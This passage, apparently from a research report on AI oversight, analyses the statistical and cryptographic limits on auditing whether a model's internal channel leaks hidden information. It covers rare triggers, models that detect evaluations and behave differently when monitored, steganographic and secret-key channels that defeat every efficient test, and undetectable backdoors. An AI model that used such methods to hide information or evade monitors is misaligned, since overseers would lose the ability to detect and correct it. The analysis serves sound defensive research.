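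For Gaussian data, Reddi and colleagues derive approximate formulas for the squared distance between the two groups' mean embeddings, which is proportional to HSIC when S is a yes-or-no variable. With the median bandwidth, this squared distance shrinks like 1/d when the groups differ in the mean of one coordinate and like 1/d² when they differ in its variance. Chance fluctuations shrink only like 1/(n√d), so the required sample size grows like √d for the difference in means and like d^1.5 for the difference in variance. Going from 10 coordinates to 4,000 multiplies the required sample size by 20 in the first case and by 8,000 in the second.

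They also note that kernel methods can falsely appear immune to the problem, because the error in estimating the squared distance has a bound that does not depend on dimension. For 10,000 prompts with a hint and 10,000 without, the bound at 95 percent confidence is about 0.19. If the hint shifts one of 4,096 coordinates by one standard deviation, someone who reads that coordinate can correctly guess whether there is a hint 69 percent of the time, but the true squared distance is below 0.0001. An overseer can easily obtain a valid upper limit on HSIC in this case, but it would rule out almost nothing.

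### Why no finite sample gives a universal upper bound

A better statistic can solve some of these problems, but one limit applies to every statistic. Suppose U takes 2⁶⁴ equally likely values, as a pair of 32-bit numbers can. Someone flips a fair coin for each possible value of U and records the results in a table, f. Let S = f(U). Anyone with the table can read S from U, so the leakage is one bit, the most that a yes-or-no variable allows. The auditor has only a sample of pairs (U, S), not the table.

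A sample of one million contains about 5 × 10¹¹ pairs of observations, and any two observations have the same U with probability 1/2⁶⁴. The probability that any value of U appears twice is therefore about 3 in 100 million. Without a repeat, every S in the sample comes from a separate coin flip, so the data have exactly the same distribution as if S were a coin flip unrelated to U.

Suppose an auditor computes an upper bound on leakage that is correct at least 95 percent of the time for every possible distribution. When S = f(U), the bound must be at least one bit in at least 95 percent of samples, on average over the possible tables. The data look almost the same when U and S are independent, so the bound must also be at least one bit in at least 95 percent of those samples, to within 3 in 100 million. The auditor therefore rarely gets a useful bound, even when the channel leaks nothing.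 The argument does not depend on how the bound is computed, so it applies to any kernel, probe or test.

This is consistent with the theorem of Rindt and colleagues that the power of the HSIC permutation test approaches 1 as the sample grows. The theorem holds for any fixed dependence, but no single sample size is large enough to detect every dependence. For the random table, an auditor could look for repeated values of U and check whether S is the same each time. With about 14 billion observations, the auditor could expect five repeats, and S would match in all five by chance only 1 time in 32. If U had 2¹²⁸ possible values, the same test would need about 4 billion times as many observations.

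No network could store a random table with 2⁶⁴ entries, which would take up about 2 billion gigabytes. Networks compute functions with much shorter descriptions, and an auditor can rule out the table by assuming that S depends smoothly on U. The upper bound then depends on that assumption, and even a short function with a secret key can defeat every efficient test at any sample size. The random-table argument also fails when U has few possible values, because repeats are then common. This is why upper bounds are possible for small alphabets.

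### The limit on lower bounds

Finite samples also limit how much leakage an auditor can prove. McAllester and Stratos (2020), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, consider any method whose lower bound on mutual information is correct with probability at least 99 percent for every distribution. Given N samples, where N is at least 50, the bound will be at most 2 ln N + 5 nats with probability at least 96 percent:

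| Samples | Largest lower bound (bits) |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 27 |
| 1 million | 47 |
| 1 billion | 67 |

The proof again relies on repeated values. McAllester and Stratos start with a distribution that has a huge number of rare values and construct a second one with only a few times N² values. We can tell the two apart only if a rare value appears twice, which is unlikely in N samples. Because the second distribution has few values, its entropy is of order ln N, and mutual information cannot exceed entropy. A lower bound that is valid for the second distribution must therefore be small, and it will be just as small for the first.

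When S is a yes-or-no variable, there is at most one bit to find, so the limit does not matter. But an overseer may want to know how much of a long text or a detailed plan passes through U. If a million samples give a certified lower bound of 40 bits, the true figure could still be 4,000. Ozair, Lynch and colleagues (2019) point out in *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* that a tight lower bound needs a sample that grows exponentially with the mutual information.

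MINE, a well-known neural estimator, came with a theorem that much smaller samples are enough for accurate estimates. McAllester and Stratos traced this claim to a misuse of Hoeffding's inequality. They suggest estimating mutual information as a difference between two entropies. This can give realistic estimates when the mutual information is large, but the result is neither an upper nor a lower bound.

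### Rare triggers

A test can also miss a leak because the leak is rare. Suppose U reveals S on one prompt in 10,000, perhaps when a certain phrase appears, and carries no information about S otherwise. The probability that 1,000 random prompts include no such case is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90 percent. The auditor needs about 30,000 prompts for a 95 percent chance of including at least one. More generally, if something never happens in n independent prompts, the auditor can say with 95 percent confidence only that its rate is below about 3/n.

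A test can still miss the leak when its sample includes one case of it. If the leak is active on a fraction p of prompts, and S is equally common on the other prompts, every covariance between a feature of U and a feature of S is p times what it would be if the leak were always active. HSIC adds up the squares of these covariances, so it is p² times as large. If the leak is active on one prompt in 10,000, HSIC is 100 million times smaller. If U varies as usual on the other prompts, an HSIC test that would need 100 prompts to detect the constant leak would need about 10 billion to detect the rare one.

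Such a leak also looks harmless when averaged over all prompts. Revealing one bit on one prompt in 10,000 amounts to at most 0.0001 bits per prompt, so even a certificate limiting average leakage to 0.001 bits per prompt would allow it. But a model that answers ten million prompts a day would leak the fact 1,000 times. An auditor who suspects a particular trigger can include it in half of the test prompts and analyse those separately. If the trigger is unknown, the auditor has to rely on the sample size or on evidence from inside the model.

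### When the model suspects a test

The calculations so far assume that the auditor's prompts come from the same distribution as the prompts the model will receive in use. Evidence from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) makes this assumption doubtful. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of cases in one test that it might be in an alignment evaluation. AISI also found that models sometimes behave differently when they are monitored.

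These findings are about behaviour and do not show that any model has a hidden channel that switches off during tests. Such a channel would be the reverse of a rare trigger, active in ordinary use and almost absent from the audit. Suppose U carried the hint only when the model did not suspect a test. If the 96 percent figure applied to an audit of 1,000 prompts, only 40 of them could reveal the leak. If the model suspected a test every time, even a million prompts would not reveal it. Adding prompts would still narrow the confidence interval, but the interval would be for leakage during tests, not in ordinary use.

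Even a valid certificate covers only prompts like those in the audit. Suppose it limits leakage to 0.01 bits for such prompts, but 10 percent of the prompts in real use differ in a way that a reader of U can recognise. Leakage on those prompts could be as high as one bit, so the overall limit is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.109 bits, about eleven times the certified figure.

The auditor could instead sample prompts from real use, but the independence test also requires the value of S for each prompt. In experiments with leaked answers, researchers know S because they planted the answers, and a planted answer can make a prompt look like a test.

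## Why is the conditional question harder to test?

The tests described so far compare two variables, usually U and S. But an overseer who reads the monitored channel K needs U to be independent of S given K, and that claim involves all three variables.

In an earlier example, U was on when exactly one of K and S was 1. The one-time pad, a classic cipher, works this way, with K and S as independent fair coin flips:

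| K | S | U | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 |

Any two of the columns K, S and U contain each combination of 0 and 1 exactly once, so every pair of variables is independent. But K and U together determine S, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. In a cipher, S would be the message, K the key and U the encrypted message.

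The variables in each of the three pairs are independent, so covariance and HSIC are zero for every pair, and a probe that reads only U or only K stays at chance however large it is. More data would not change these results. S can leak this way even if nobody designs a key, because any labelled concept that is on in half of the prompts and unrelated to the hint would work as one.

An overseer could catch this model by testing whether K and U together are independent of S. However, that test also rejects independence when K alone reveals the hint, as a good monitored channel should, so it doesn't show what U adds to K, which is what the overseer needs to know.

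When K has only a few values, the overseer can check for a leak by grouping the prompts by K. In the example, U equals S wherever K is 0 and is the opposite of S wherever K is 1, so about 20 prompts would expose the leak. To get a p-value, the overseer runs the usual permutation test but shuffles S only among prompts with the same K. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026) prove in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* that this local permutation test keeps the false alarm rate at or below the chosen level for every distribution and sample size. But the test needs prompts that share a value of K. Concept scores are usually real numbers, and if every prompt has a different value of K, there is nothing to shuffle and the test never detects a leak.

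### The impossibility theorem

No test solves this problem in general. Shah and Peters (2019), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, consider tests that raise a false alarm at most 5 percent of the time, whatever the distribution. They prove that if K is continuous, such a test also detects any real conditional dependence at most 5 percent of the time, which is no better than ignoring the data and rejecting independence at random one time in 20.

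The exact statement concerns joint distributions of (U, S, K) that have a density. Let P₀ be the set of these in which U and S are independent given K, and let Q₀ be the set of all the others. For every sample size, every level α between 0 and 1 and every test, including tests that use random numbers:

if Pr(reject) ≤ α under every distribution in P₀, then Pr(reject) ≤ α under every distribution in Q₀.

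The theorem still holds if all the variables are bounded. It also holds if S is a yes-or-no variable, because only K has to be continuous.

No valid test of conditional independence has power against any conditional dependence, however much data it uses. Ordinary independence is much easier to test, because the permutation test detects any fixed dependence given enough data.

The proof starts with any distribution in which U and S are dependent given K, and constructs a conditionally independent one that the test cannot distinguish from it. If all three variables lie between 0 and 1, the proof can cut U and K to their first 50 binary digits, then form a new K by writing U's digits after K's. The new K differs from the old one by less than 10⁻¹⁵, but its later digits contain the shortened U. Because the new K determines U, U and S are independent given the new K. Adding noise too small to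 obscure U's digits gives the new distribution a density.

The two data sets are almost identical, so a test that often rejects for the original will also often reject for the copy, where rejection is a false alarm. The false alarm rate cannot exceed α, so the detection rate cannot exceed it either. However, a test could be sensitive to tiny changes in the data, so Shah and Peters consider many ways of hiding the digits and show that at least one works.

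*On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example. U and S each include the digit in the thirtieth decimal place of a random number K, plus separate noise. U and S look strongly dependent and K seems irrelevant, even though K completely explains their dependence.

An overseer might want this false alarm. If the explanation is in the thirtieth decimal place of a concept score, K contains it only in a formal sense, and someone who reads the scores to two decimals won't see it.

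### Chains of thought rarely repeat

Computers store numbers to finite precision, and a written chain of thought is a string of discrete tokens, so K is never truly continuous. This discreteness helps very little, and a shorter proof in Angelopoulos and colleagues' book shows why.

If a list of a billion examples is drawn from any distribution in which K is continuous, no value of K appears twice on the list. In samples from the list, K therefore determines both U and S, so U and S are conditionally independent given K. A valid test at the 5 percent level must reject at most 5 percent of the time on samples from such lists. But 1,000 draws from the list will almost certainly all be different entries, and if they are, they have the same distribution as 1,000 fresh draws from the original. The test's power against the original distribution is therefore at most 5.05 percent, and a longer list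 brings this limit as close to 5 percent as we like.

In an exercise, Angelopoulos and colleagues extend the argument to a discrete K, where power can exceed α by at most the probability that some value of K occurs more than once in the sample. If there is a 1 percent chance that at least two chains of thought in an audit match word for word, no valid test at the 5 percent level can detect a conditional dependence more than 6 percent of the time.

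### Uniform and pointwise control

Many practical tests guarantee less than the theorem requires. One example is the t-test, the standard test of whether an average is zero. A bet that wins $1 with probability 0.999999 and otherwise loses $999,999 has an average payoff of exactly zero. But 99.9 percent of samples of 1,000 bets contain only wins, and a t-test on those samples would wrongly indicate a positive average (assuming the wins vary by a fraction of a cent, since the test needs some variation). With a billion bets, the false-alarm rate is close to 5 percent, but a bet with a rarer and larger loss would still cause frequent false alarms at that sample size.

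The t-test has pointwise control, meaning that for each distribution with finite variance, its false-alarm rate approaches the chosen level as the sample grows. Uniform control requires a single sample size beyond which the rate stays near that level for all these distributions, and no such size exists for the t-test.

Shah and Peters ruled out useful tests with uniform control. This left open whether conditional independence could have a test like the t-test, with pointwise control and eventual detection of every dependence. Two published papers had implied that it could, but their proofs contained errors. Sutherland (*Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable*, 2026) proves that no such test exists. For any test with pointwise level α and any ε above zero, there is some conditional dependence that the test detects with probability below α + ε at all large enough sample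 sizes.

The construction divides the range of K into thin stripes and sets U and S both to 1 in the odd stripes and both to 0 in the even ones. K fixes the values of U and S, so they are independent given K. An auditor whose sample is too small to reveal the stripes sees two variables that always match and seem unrelated to K.

A larger sample would reveal the stripes, so a single set of them cannot keep causing false alarms as the sample grows. Sutherland therefore combines infinitely many sets in one distribution, each in its own section of K's range and each rarer than the last. The stripes in each section are thin enough to cause false alarms at a particular sample size. If a test eventually detected every dependence, this conditionally independent distribution would cause false alarms at infinitely many sample sizes, so the test would not have pointwise control.

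Pointwise control still allows more than uniform control does. Sutherland defines a measure of conditional dependence, Δ, which lies between 0 and 1 and is zero only under conditional independence, and constructs an estimate that converges to Δ for every distribution. The test rejects with probability

α + (1 − α) × min(1, estimated Δ / δ)

where δ is a threshold that the auditor chooses. With α = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, a dependence of 0.02 leads to rejection 24 percent of the time in the long run, and the test almost always detects a dependence of 0.1 or more. Power is above α for every dependence, however small.

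Below the threshold, the extra power comes from a weighted coin flip, so the overseer would learn more from the estimate itself. The larger problem is that the guarantee comes without a sample size, so an overseer with 10,000 prompts cannot tell from it whether that is enough. The estimate's rate of convergence depends on the unknown distribution, and a rate that held for all distributions would contradict Shah and Peters' theorem. If the threshold were lowered as the sample grew, the test would eventually detect every dependence, but pointwise control would fail.

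### Exceptions that a developer could arrange

A developer can make K discrete by rounding every concept score to a few levels and passing only the rounded scores to the final layer. Prompts with the same K then become rarer as the number of concepts grows. Ten on-or-off concepts have 1,024 combinations, and if all are equally likely, 10,000 prompts contain about 49,000 pairs with the same K. Forty concepts have about a trillion combinations, and the same sample would almost certainly contain no matching pair. Real concepts tend to occur together, which produces more matches, but Steerling-8B has more than 33,000 concepts.

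Testing also becomes possible if the overseer knows the distribution of S given K, or of U given K. For a written chain of thought, a developer can meet this condition because a language model assigns a probability to every text it might write. Suppose the overseer flips a fair coin for each question to decide whether to add a leaked answer to the prompt, and then samples a chain of thought. Running the model on both versions of the prompt gives the probability of that text with and without the leak. If the text is three times as likely with the leak, Bayes' rule gives a 75 percent probability that the leak is present.

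The overseer can then repeatedly redraw S for every question from these probabilities and check whether U matches the real values of S better than the redrawn ones. This test has a guaranteed false-alarm rate at every sample size. It answers the conditional question for someone who reads both the question and the chain of thought, but it works only for facts the overseer can plant at random.

There is no such formula for concept scores, but the developer can estimate the distribution of U given K by recording U and K on as many prompts as the budget allows. This doesn't require knowing S for any of those prompts.

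A smoothness assumption allows the overseer to treat prompts with similar values of K as if they had the same value. Suppose that changing K by some amount changes the distribution of U by at most L times that amount, measured by the Hellinger distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. The overseer divides the range of K into bins of width h and shuffles within bins. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the false-alarm rate is then at most

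α + L h √(2n)

With 1,000 prompts, one concept score between 0 and 1, and L = 1, bins must be about 0.0002 wide to keep the excess below one percentage point. If the scores are evenly spread, about 110 pairs of prompts share a bin and can be shuffled. With two concepts, there are about 20 million bins and the expected number of such pairs is 0.02, so there is usually nothing to shuffle.

Choosing the bins after seeing the values of K uses the data more efficiently. Chen, Hore and Barber (2026) take this approach in *Local permutation tests for conditional independence*. They show that even with only two neighbouring observations per bin, the test loses only limited power when the distributions are smooth.

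The overseer has to know L, because Sutherland's result still applies to smooth distributions that share no common limit on how fast they change. A developer can guarantee a value for L by adding noise to K. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, independent of everything else, and the original score is between 0 and 1, then L is at most 0.18/σ². Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 gives a limit of 18, which would require bins 18 times narrower than in the example. More noise would lower the limit but make the concept less useful.

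Rounding the scores or adding noise to them changes the question being tested to whether U adds anything to the altered scores. That is the right question if the overseer and the final layer receive only the altered scores. A U that copies the original scores would then rightly count as a leak, because it contains details that the overseer can't see.

*Testing conditional independence under isotonicity* (Hore, Soloff and colleagues, 2026) replaces the smoothness assumption with one about direction. Here, that means assuming that a leaked answer (the hint) never becomes less likely as the "worked solution" score rises. The overseer pairs prompts so that one has a lower score but a U that suggests a hint. If U adds nothing to K, the hint should appear in the lower-scoring prompt no more often than in the other. If it consistently appears there more often, U must contain something that K lacks.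 This test limits false alarms at every sample size and needs no value for L. The assumption is plausible for a concept trained to track the hint, but less so for an arbitrary one.

### What goes wrong with kernel tests

Most practical tests of conditional independence rely on regression. Shah and Peters propose the generalised covariance measure, which works as follows when U and S are single numbers:

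1. Predict U from K and S from K, using any regression method.
2. Subtract the predictions to get two residuals for each prompt.
3. Multiply the two residuals, and average the products over all prompts.
4. Divide by the standard error, and reject if the result is far from zero.

The false-alarm rate approaches the chosen level if the two regressions are accurate enough. The main condition is that the product of their mean squared errors shrinks faster than 1/n, where n is the number of prompts. With 10,000 prompts, this roughly means that both errors should be well below 0.01 when each variable is scaled to variance 1.

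But the generalised covariance measure misses the dependence in the one-time pad. The covariance between U and S is +1/4 where K is 0 and −1/4 where K is 1, so the average is zero. Weighting the products of the residuals by K would keep the two values from cancelling. The kernel conditional independence test (KCI) does this with a kernel on K, comparing the residuals of prompts that have similar values of K. It can also replace U and S with kernel features, as HSIC does.

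He et al. studied why KCI often fails in practice. They proved that if the overseer knew the true conditional averages of the kernel features, a test with a simple threshold would limit false alarms at every sample size and, with enough data, detect any dependence. The impossibility therefore comes entirely from having to estimate those averages.

Regression errors cause false alarms when the two regressions are wrong in the same places. If both predictions are too low for high values of K, both residuals are too high there, and the shared error looks like dependence. In an experiment with a nominal level of 5 percent, the false-alarm rate was 21 percent when the same coordinates of K determined both the averages and the dependence, and 10 percent when different coordinates did. Collecting more test data makes the problem worse if the regressions stay the same, because the rejection threshold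 shrinks toward zero while the bias from the regression errors does not.

The width of the kernel on K strongly affects whether the test detects real dependence. He et al. simulated two variables whose correlation alternates between positive and negative as K changes. A wide kernel mixes regions where the correlations have opposite signs, so they cancel, while a narrow one leaves too few prompts to compare. Earlier work had reused the kernel from the regressions, but the best width for predicting U from K may be very different from the best width for detecting dependence.

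Choosing the kernel width that maximised estimated power helped the test detect dependence. But when the regressions were trained on only 200 examples, some widths produced many false alarms, and the selection method tended to pick those widths because regression error inflated their estimated power. With 1,000 training examples, false alarms stayed under control at every width. In ordinary independence testing, the permutation test would have protected the overseer from these excess false alarms. In conditional testing, the overseer may see a rejection because the regression was poor, or a pass because the kernel was poorly chosen.

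### Removing S from U can create a leak

A developer might respond by removing all information about S from U. That can make the conditional leak larger. In the earlier example, the concept "worked solution" was on for 90 percent of prompts with a hint and 10 percent of those without, and U added nothing to what it revealed. Now suppose training makes U independent of the hint but leaves it partly dependent on the concept. The unit might then be on at these rates:

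| | No hint | Hint |
|---|---|---|
| K off | 45% | 5% |
| K on | 95% | 55% |

Overall, U is on for half of the prompts with a hint and half of those without, so U and S would pass an independence test. But among prompts with K on, U is on much more often without a hint than with one. For someone who also reads K, U adds 0.05 bits of information about the hint.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* proves that this conflict is unavoidable. Suppose K and S are yes-or-no variables that are associated with each other, and U is independent of S. Then no score computed from U can be independent of S given K and still be informative about K. To see why, suppose a score is independent of S given K. For any range of values that the score might fall in,

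Pr(range | S = 1) − Pr(range | S = 0) = β × [Pr(range | K = 1) − Pr(range | K = 0)]

where β = Pr(K = 1 | S = 1) − Pr(K = 1 | S = 0). Because U is independent of S, the left side is zero. Because K and S are associated, β is not zero. The bracket must therefore be zero, which means that the score says nothing about K. A parallel result covers linear erasure, with averages in place of probabilities.

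In the paper's main test, a hospital shares embeddings (numerical summaries) of 19,237 chest X-rays so that others can detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. K is the diagnosis and S is the presence of a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. The two are strongly associated, since 88 percent of the images with a tube show a pneumothorax, compared with 11 percent of those without. The researchers removed the tube information with LEACE, the linear erasure method described earlier.

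The leakage measure is the probability that a classifier gives a higher score to an image with a tube than to one without, so chance is 0.5. Two standard audits found no problem. A linear probe scored exactly 0.5 on the data used for erasure, as LEACE guarantees. The best classifier given only the embeddings scored 0.804 on new images, below the 0.886 achieved using the diagnosis alone, so the embeddings seemed to add nothing to the diagnosis. But among images with the same diagnosis, a classifier scored 0.771 after erasure (95 percent interval 0.744 to 0.797), compared with 0.870 before.

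The conflict in the theorem accounts for only a small part of that 0.771. A linear classifier scored 0.606 within diagnoses. When the researchers fitted the eraser on the same embeddings they released, which removes sampling error from the erasure, the linear classifier scored 0.564 in one diagnosis group and 0.530 in the other. Most of the leak was nonlinear information, which LEACE is not designed to remove.

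The same is true of the larger experiment, which used 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of faces and four image models. After erasure, average scores within task classes were 0.860 to 0.900, and 91.5 to 97.3 percent of the original margin over chance remained. The attributes in most pairs were only weakly associated, and classifiers that were not given the task label did almost as well.

The researchers also tried erasing the attribute separately within each diagnosis, which gives up overall independence. A linear classifier's score for detecting pneumothorax, which LEACE had lowered from 0.907 to 0.731, recovered to 0.865. The best classifier for tubes within a diagnosis still scored 0.767, because this erasure method is also linear.

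## What can a channel hide if it is encoded on purpose?

In the cases so far, information about S ended up in U as a by-product of training. Such information is much harder to find if someone has arranged U to conceal it. Steganography hides a message inside a signal so that an observer can't tell a message is there, whereas encryption hides only the message's content.

### The prisoners' problem

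The standard setting for steganography is the prisoners' problem, which the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons posed in 1983. Two prisoners in separate cells want to plan an escape, but the warden reads every message between them and will act on any sign of a code. In an audit, the part of the network that computes U corresponds to one prisoner, whatever later reads U corresponds to the other, and the overseer corresponds to the warden.

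Because the warden might forge messages, Simmons's prisoners could attach authentication bits to show that a message is genuine. *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* summarises the result that some of these bits can carry a secret instead. With ten authentication bits, a forger has one chance in 1,024 of guessing them all. If the prisoners use one of the ten for a hidden message, the forger's chance rises to one in 512, and the open text stays the same. Under reasonable conditions, detecting the hidden channel is as hard as breaking the cipher behind the authentication.

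### Relative entropy and detection

Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treats the warden's task as a statistical test between two explanations for a signal. Let P₀ be the distribution of innocent signals and P₁ the distribution of signals that contain a hidden message. The relative entropy between them is

D(P₀‖P₁) = Σ P₀(x) log₂ [P₀(x) / P₁(x)]

Relative entropy is zero exactly when the two distributions are the same. A hiding system is ε-secure if the relative entropy is at most ε, and perfectly secure if it is zero.

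This definition limits every possible detector. Let α be the detector's rate of false alarms and β the rate at which it misses hidden messages. A detector turns a signal into a yes or a no, and processing a signal can't increase relative entropy, so the relative entropy between the detector's answers in the two cases is also at most ε:

α log₂ [α / (1 − β)] + (1 − α) log₂ [(1 − α) / β] ≤ ε

If ε is 0.01 bits, a detector that never raises a false alarm misses at least 99.3 percent of hidden messages, and one with a 5 percent false alarm rate catches at most 8 percent.

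Unless security is perfect, it weakens as signals accumulate, because the relative entropies of independent signals add up. After 1,000 signals at 0.01 bits each, the total is 10 bits, and the bound allows a detector without false alarms to miss hidden messages as little as 0.1 percent of the time.

Cachin warns that the definition's usefulness depends on how accurately it describes innocent signals. A message encrypted with a one-time pad consists of random bits, so it is perfectly secure if innocent prisoners also send random bits, but no real warden would allow that. For a network's activations, P₀ would be the distribution of U in a model that hides nothing, and an overseer who had such a model would have little need for the test.

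### The distribution of messages does not fix the leakage

Cachin's warden has only the signals, whereas an independence test also uses the true value of S for each one. Pandey, Duttagupta and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages*, prove how much an auditor loses without those values. They consider an AI agent that knows some private facts, S, and sends messages, U, to another agent. Their auditor knows the exact distributions of S and of U, how an honest sender behaves and how the receiver reacts to each message, but not which facts lay behind which message.

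The theorem is that the leakage, I(U;S), can then be any number from 0 to

G = H(S) + H(U) − min H(S,U)

Here H is entropy, and the minimum is over all joint distributions that agree with the known distributions of S and U. A sender can leak nothing by ignoring S and picking messages at random, or leak G bits by making messages depend on S as strongly as the two distributions allow. Mixing the two strategies can produce any leakage in between, so the message distribution determines the leakage only if S or U never varies.

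For example, let S be a fair coin flip, and suppose an agent must send message A two thirds of the time and message B one third. One agent could do this by ignoring S. Another could always send A when S is 0, and send B two thirds of the time when S is 1. Both agents' messages have the same distribution, but the second agent leaks 0.459 bits per message, which is the maximum here. Over two rounds, an agent that knows both values of S in advance can leak up to 1.394 bits, more than twice the one-round maximum.

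Checking that an agent does its job doesn't show whether it is leaking private information. Suppose an agent sends each incident report to one of 16 destinations, and its message contains the destination and one spare bit. An honest agent sets the spare bit at random, so the message reveals only the four bits the task requires. A dishonest agent copies a private bit into the spare position and reveals five. The destinations, messages and actions have the same joint distribution in both cases. Pandey and colleagues also tested a small open language model with a sender designed to preserve the message distribution. A reader recovered the private bit in 97.7 percent of rounds, while every monitor that lacked the true bit stayed near chance.

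An auditor who has the true private bit for each message can easily catch the agent that copies it into the spare bit, because an honest agent's spare bit would match the private bit in all ten of ten messages with a probability of only 1 in 1,024. This comparison is an independence test between U and S, but Pandey and colleagues point out that it also fails if the sender and the reader share a secret key.

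### Why a secret key defeats independence tests

In 2002, Hopper, Langford and von Ahn, in *Provably Secure Steganography*, defined security by what a warden can compute in a reasonable time. Their warden chooses the hidden messages, and so knows S, as an auditor with labelled data does. The definition takes the form of a game:

1. The warden draws as many innocent signals as they like.
2. The warden submits messages to a box and receives signals back. The box contains either the hiding system, with a random key that the warden doesn't know, or a source of innocent signals that ignores the submitted messages.
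3. The warden guesses which of the two is in the box.

The warden's advantage is the probability that the warden guesses "hiding system" when one is in use, minus the probability of the same guess when none is. The system is secure if every warden with limited computing time has a negligible advantage. Hopper and colleagues prove that secure systems exist for any channel with enough randomness, provided that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most of modern cryptography assumes that such functions exist. Conversely, any secure hiding system would yield a one-way function.

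The proof uses a pseudorandom function. A short secret key, k, selects a function F_k, and an efficient algorithm that can query F_k but doesn't have the key cannot distinguish it from a random function. The same kind of proof gives a limit on dependence measures.

Suppose U consists of a fresh 128-bit random string r and a masked bit v = S ⊕ F_k(r), where ⊕ flips S whenever F_k(r) is 1. This works like a one-time pad, except that the same short key is used for every prompt. Anyone with the key can recover S exactly, so U leaks one full bit.

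Now take any efficient independence test. Let p₁ be the probability that it rejects independence on these data, and p₀ the probability that it does so when v is a coin flip unrelated to S. The test can then be turned into an attack on the pseudorandom function:

1. Take a box that contains either F_k or a table of coin flips.
2. Draw n strings r and n values of S, query the box for each string, and mask each S with the answer.
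3. Run the test on the n pairs, and guess "F_k" if it rejects independence.

If the box contains F_k, the test receives data of the kind described above and rejects with probability p₁. If the box contains the table, every answer is a new coin flip unless some string r occurs twice, so the test rejects with a probability that differs from p₀ by at most the probability of a repeat. The difference between p₁ and p₀ therefore can't exceed the advantage of the best efficient attack on F_k plus the probability of a repeat, which is about 10⁻²¹ for a billion prompts. A test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate would detect this leak only about 5 percent of the time.

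The proof holds regardless of how the test works, so it covers the cross-covariance penalty, HSIC with any kernel that a computer can evaluate quickly, and any probe, including the time spent training it. It also covers tests that condition on K, as long as K contains no trace of the key.

An HSIC permutation test with characteristic kernels would eventually detect the dependence, but only with more data than anyone could process. Unlike in the earlier example of a random table, the auditor has enough observations, because about 150 pairs contain enough information to identify the key. A wrong key fits 148 pairs by chance with probability 1/2¹⁴⁸, so the chance that any wrong key among the 2¹²⁸ possible keys fits them all is about one in a million. But trying every key would take about ten trillion years at a billion billion keys per second.

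### What an auditor can do with the weights

The proof assumes the attacker doesn't have the key. A network that computes the masked bit must contain the key k in some form, so an auditor with the network's weights has the key too.

That doesn't help the tests as overseers usually run them. HSIC and ordinary probes use recorded values of U and S and ignore the weights, so the proof still applies to them. If the model's later layers read the hidden bit, they contain the key, and an auditor could do better by building a probe from those layers. This would not help if the intended reader were outside the model. Hopper and colleagues note that their approach has a public-key version, in which the sender needs only a public key and the recipient alone holds the private key that decodes the message. A model using that version would have nothing in its weights that could decode the message.

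The auditor might still recognise the hiding mechanism in the weights. The closest results on whether this is always possible concern backdoors, secret mechanisms that let someone with a key control a model's output by slightly changing the input. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022), a backdoor is black-box undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one using queries alone, and white-box undetectable if no efficient algorithm can do so even with the complete weights. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) applies the white-box definition to larger networks. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves a stronger form of undetectability for a restricted class of deep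 networks.

| Result | What the auditor has | Networks covered | Assumption behind undetectability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, using digital signatures | Queries only | Any classifier | One-way functions exist |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, using random features | Weights and training data | One hidden layer with random weights | Lattice problems or a sparse statistics problem are hard |
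| *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* | Weights | Networks that already contain scrambled programs | Secure program obfuscation |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Weights and unlimited computing power | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer | None |

In the white-box construction with random features, the trainer runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers that set the first layer. These numbers look like ordinary Gaussian draws but contain a pattern along a secret direction. Finding the pattern is as hard as solving lattice problems that cryptographers believe are intractable.

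For this type of network, no efficient audit can usefully certify that a model is free of backdoors, because the backdoors are undetectable. An efficient audit that passes 90 percent of honestly trained models must also pass about 90 percent of backdoored ones, since otherwise its results could be used to tell the two apart. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client instead supply the random numbers for training and verify that the trainer used them. They concede that this works only if the client already knows which training algorithm to request.

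Each construction has substantial limits. Bogdanov and colleagues report that in the 2022 lattice-based construction, someone without the key can efficiently manipulate the model more strongly than the key holder can, so the hidden backdoor gives its owner no special power. They also describe the constructions that rely on obfuscation as far from practical, partly because even the honest models must contain obfuscated programs.

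The paper's own backdoor is a secret vector. Adding it to any input leaves the network's output almost unchanged, so the owner can make very different inputs look alike to the later layers. Under standard lattice assumptions, nobody else can efficiently find such pairs of inputs. If the first layer compresses n inputs to m outputs, no test can distinguish backdoored networks from clean ones with an advantage above roughly √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. Compressing a million inputs to 100 outputs would limit the advantage to about 0.01. The proof also requires whole-number inputs and later layers that neither stretch nor shrink distances too much.

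These results refute the general claim that an auditor with the weights can always find what a trainer has hidden. However, none of them covers a transformer trained in the usual way, and all of them require someone to tamper deliberately with the random numbers or the weights. The tampering also hides a way of manipulating outputs rather than a fact about the current prompt.

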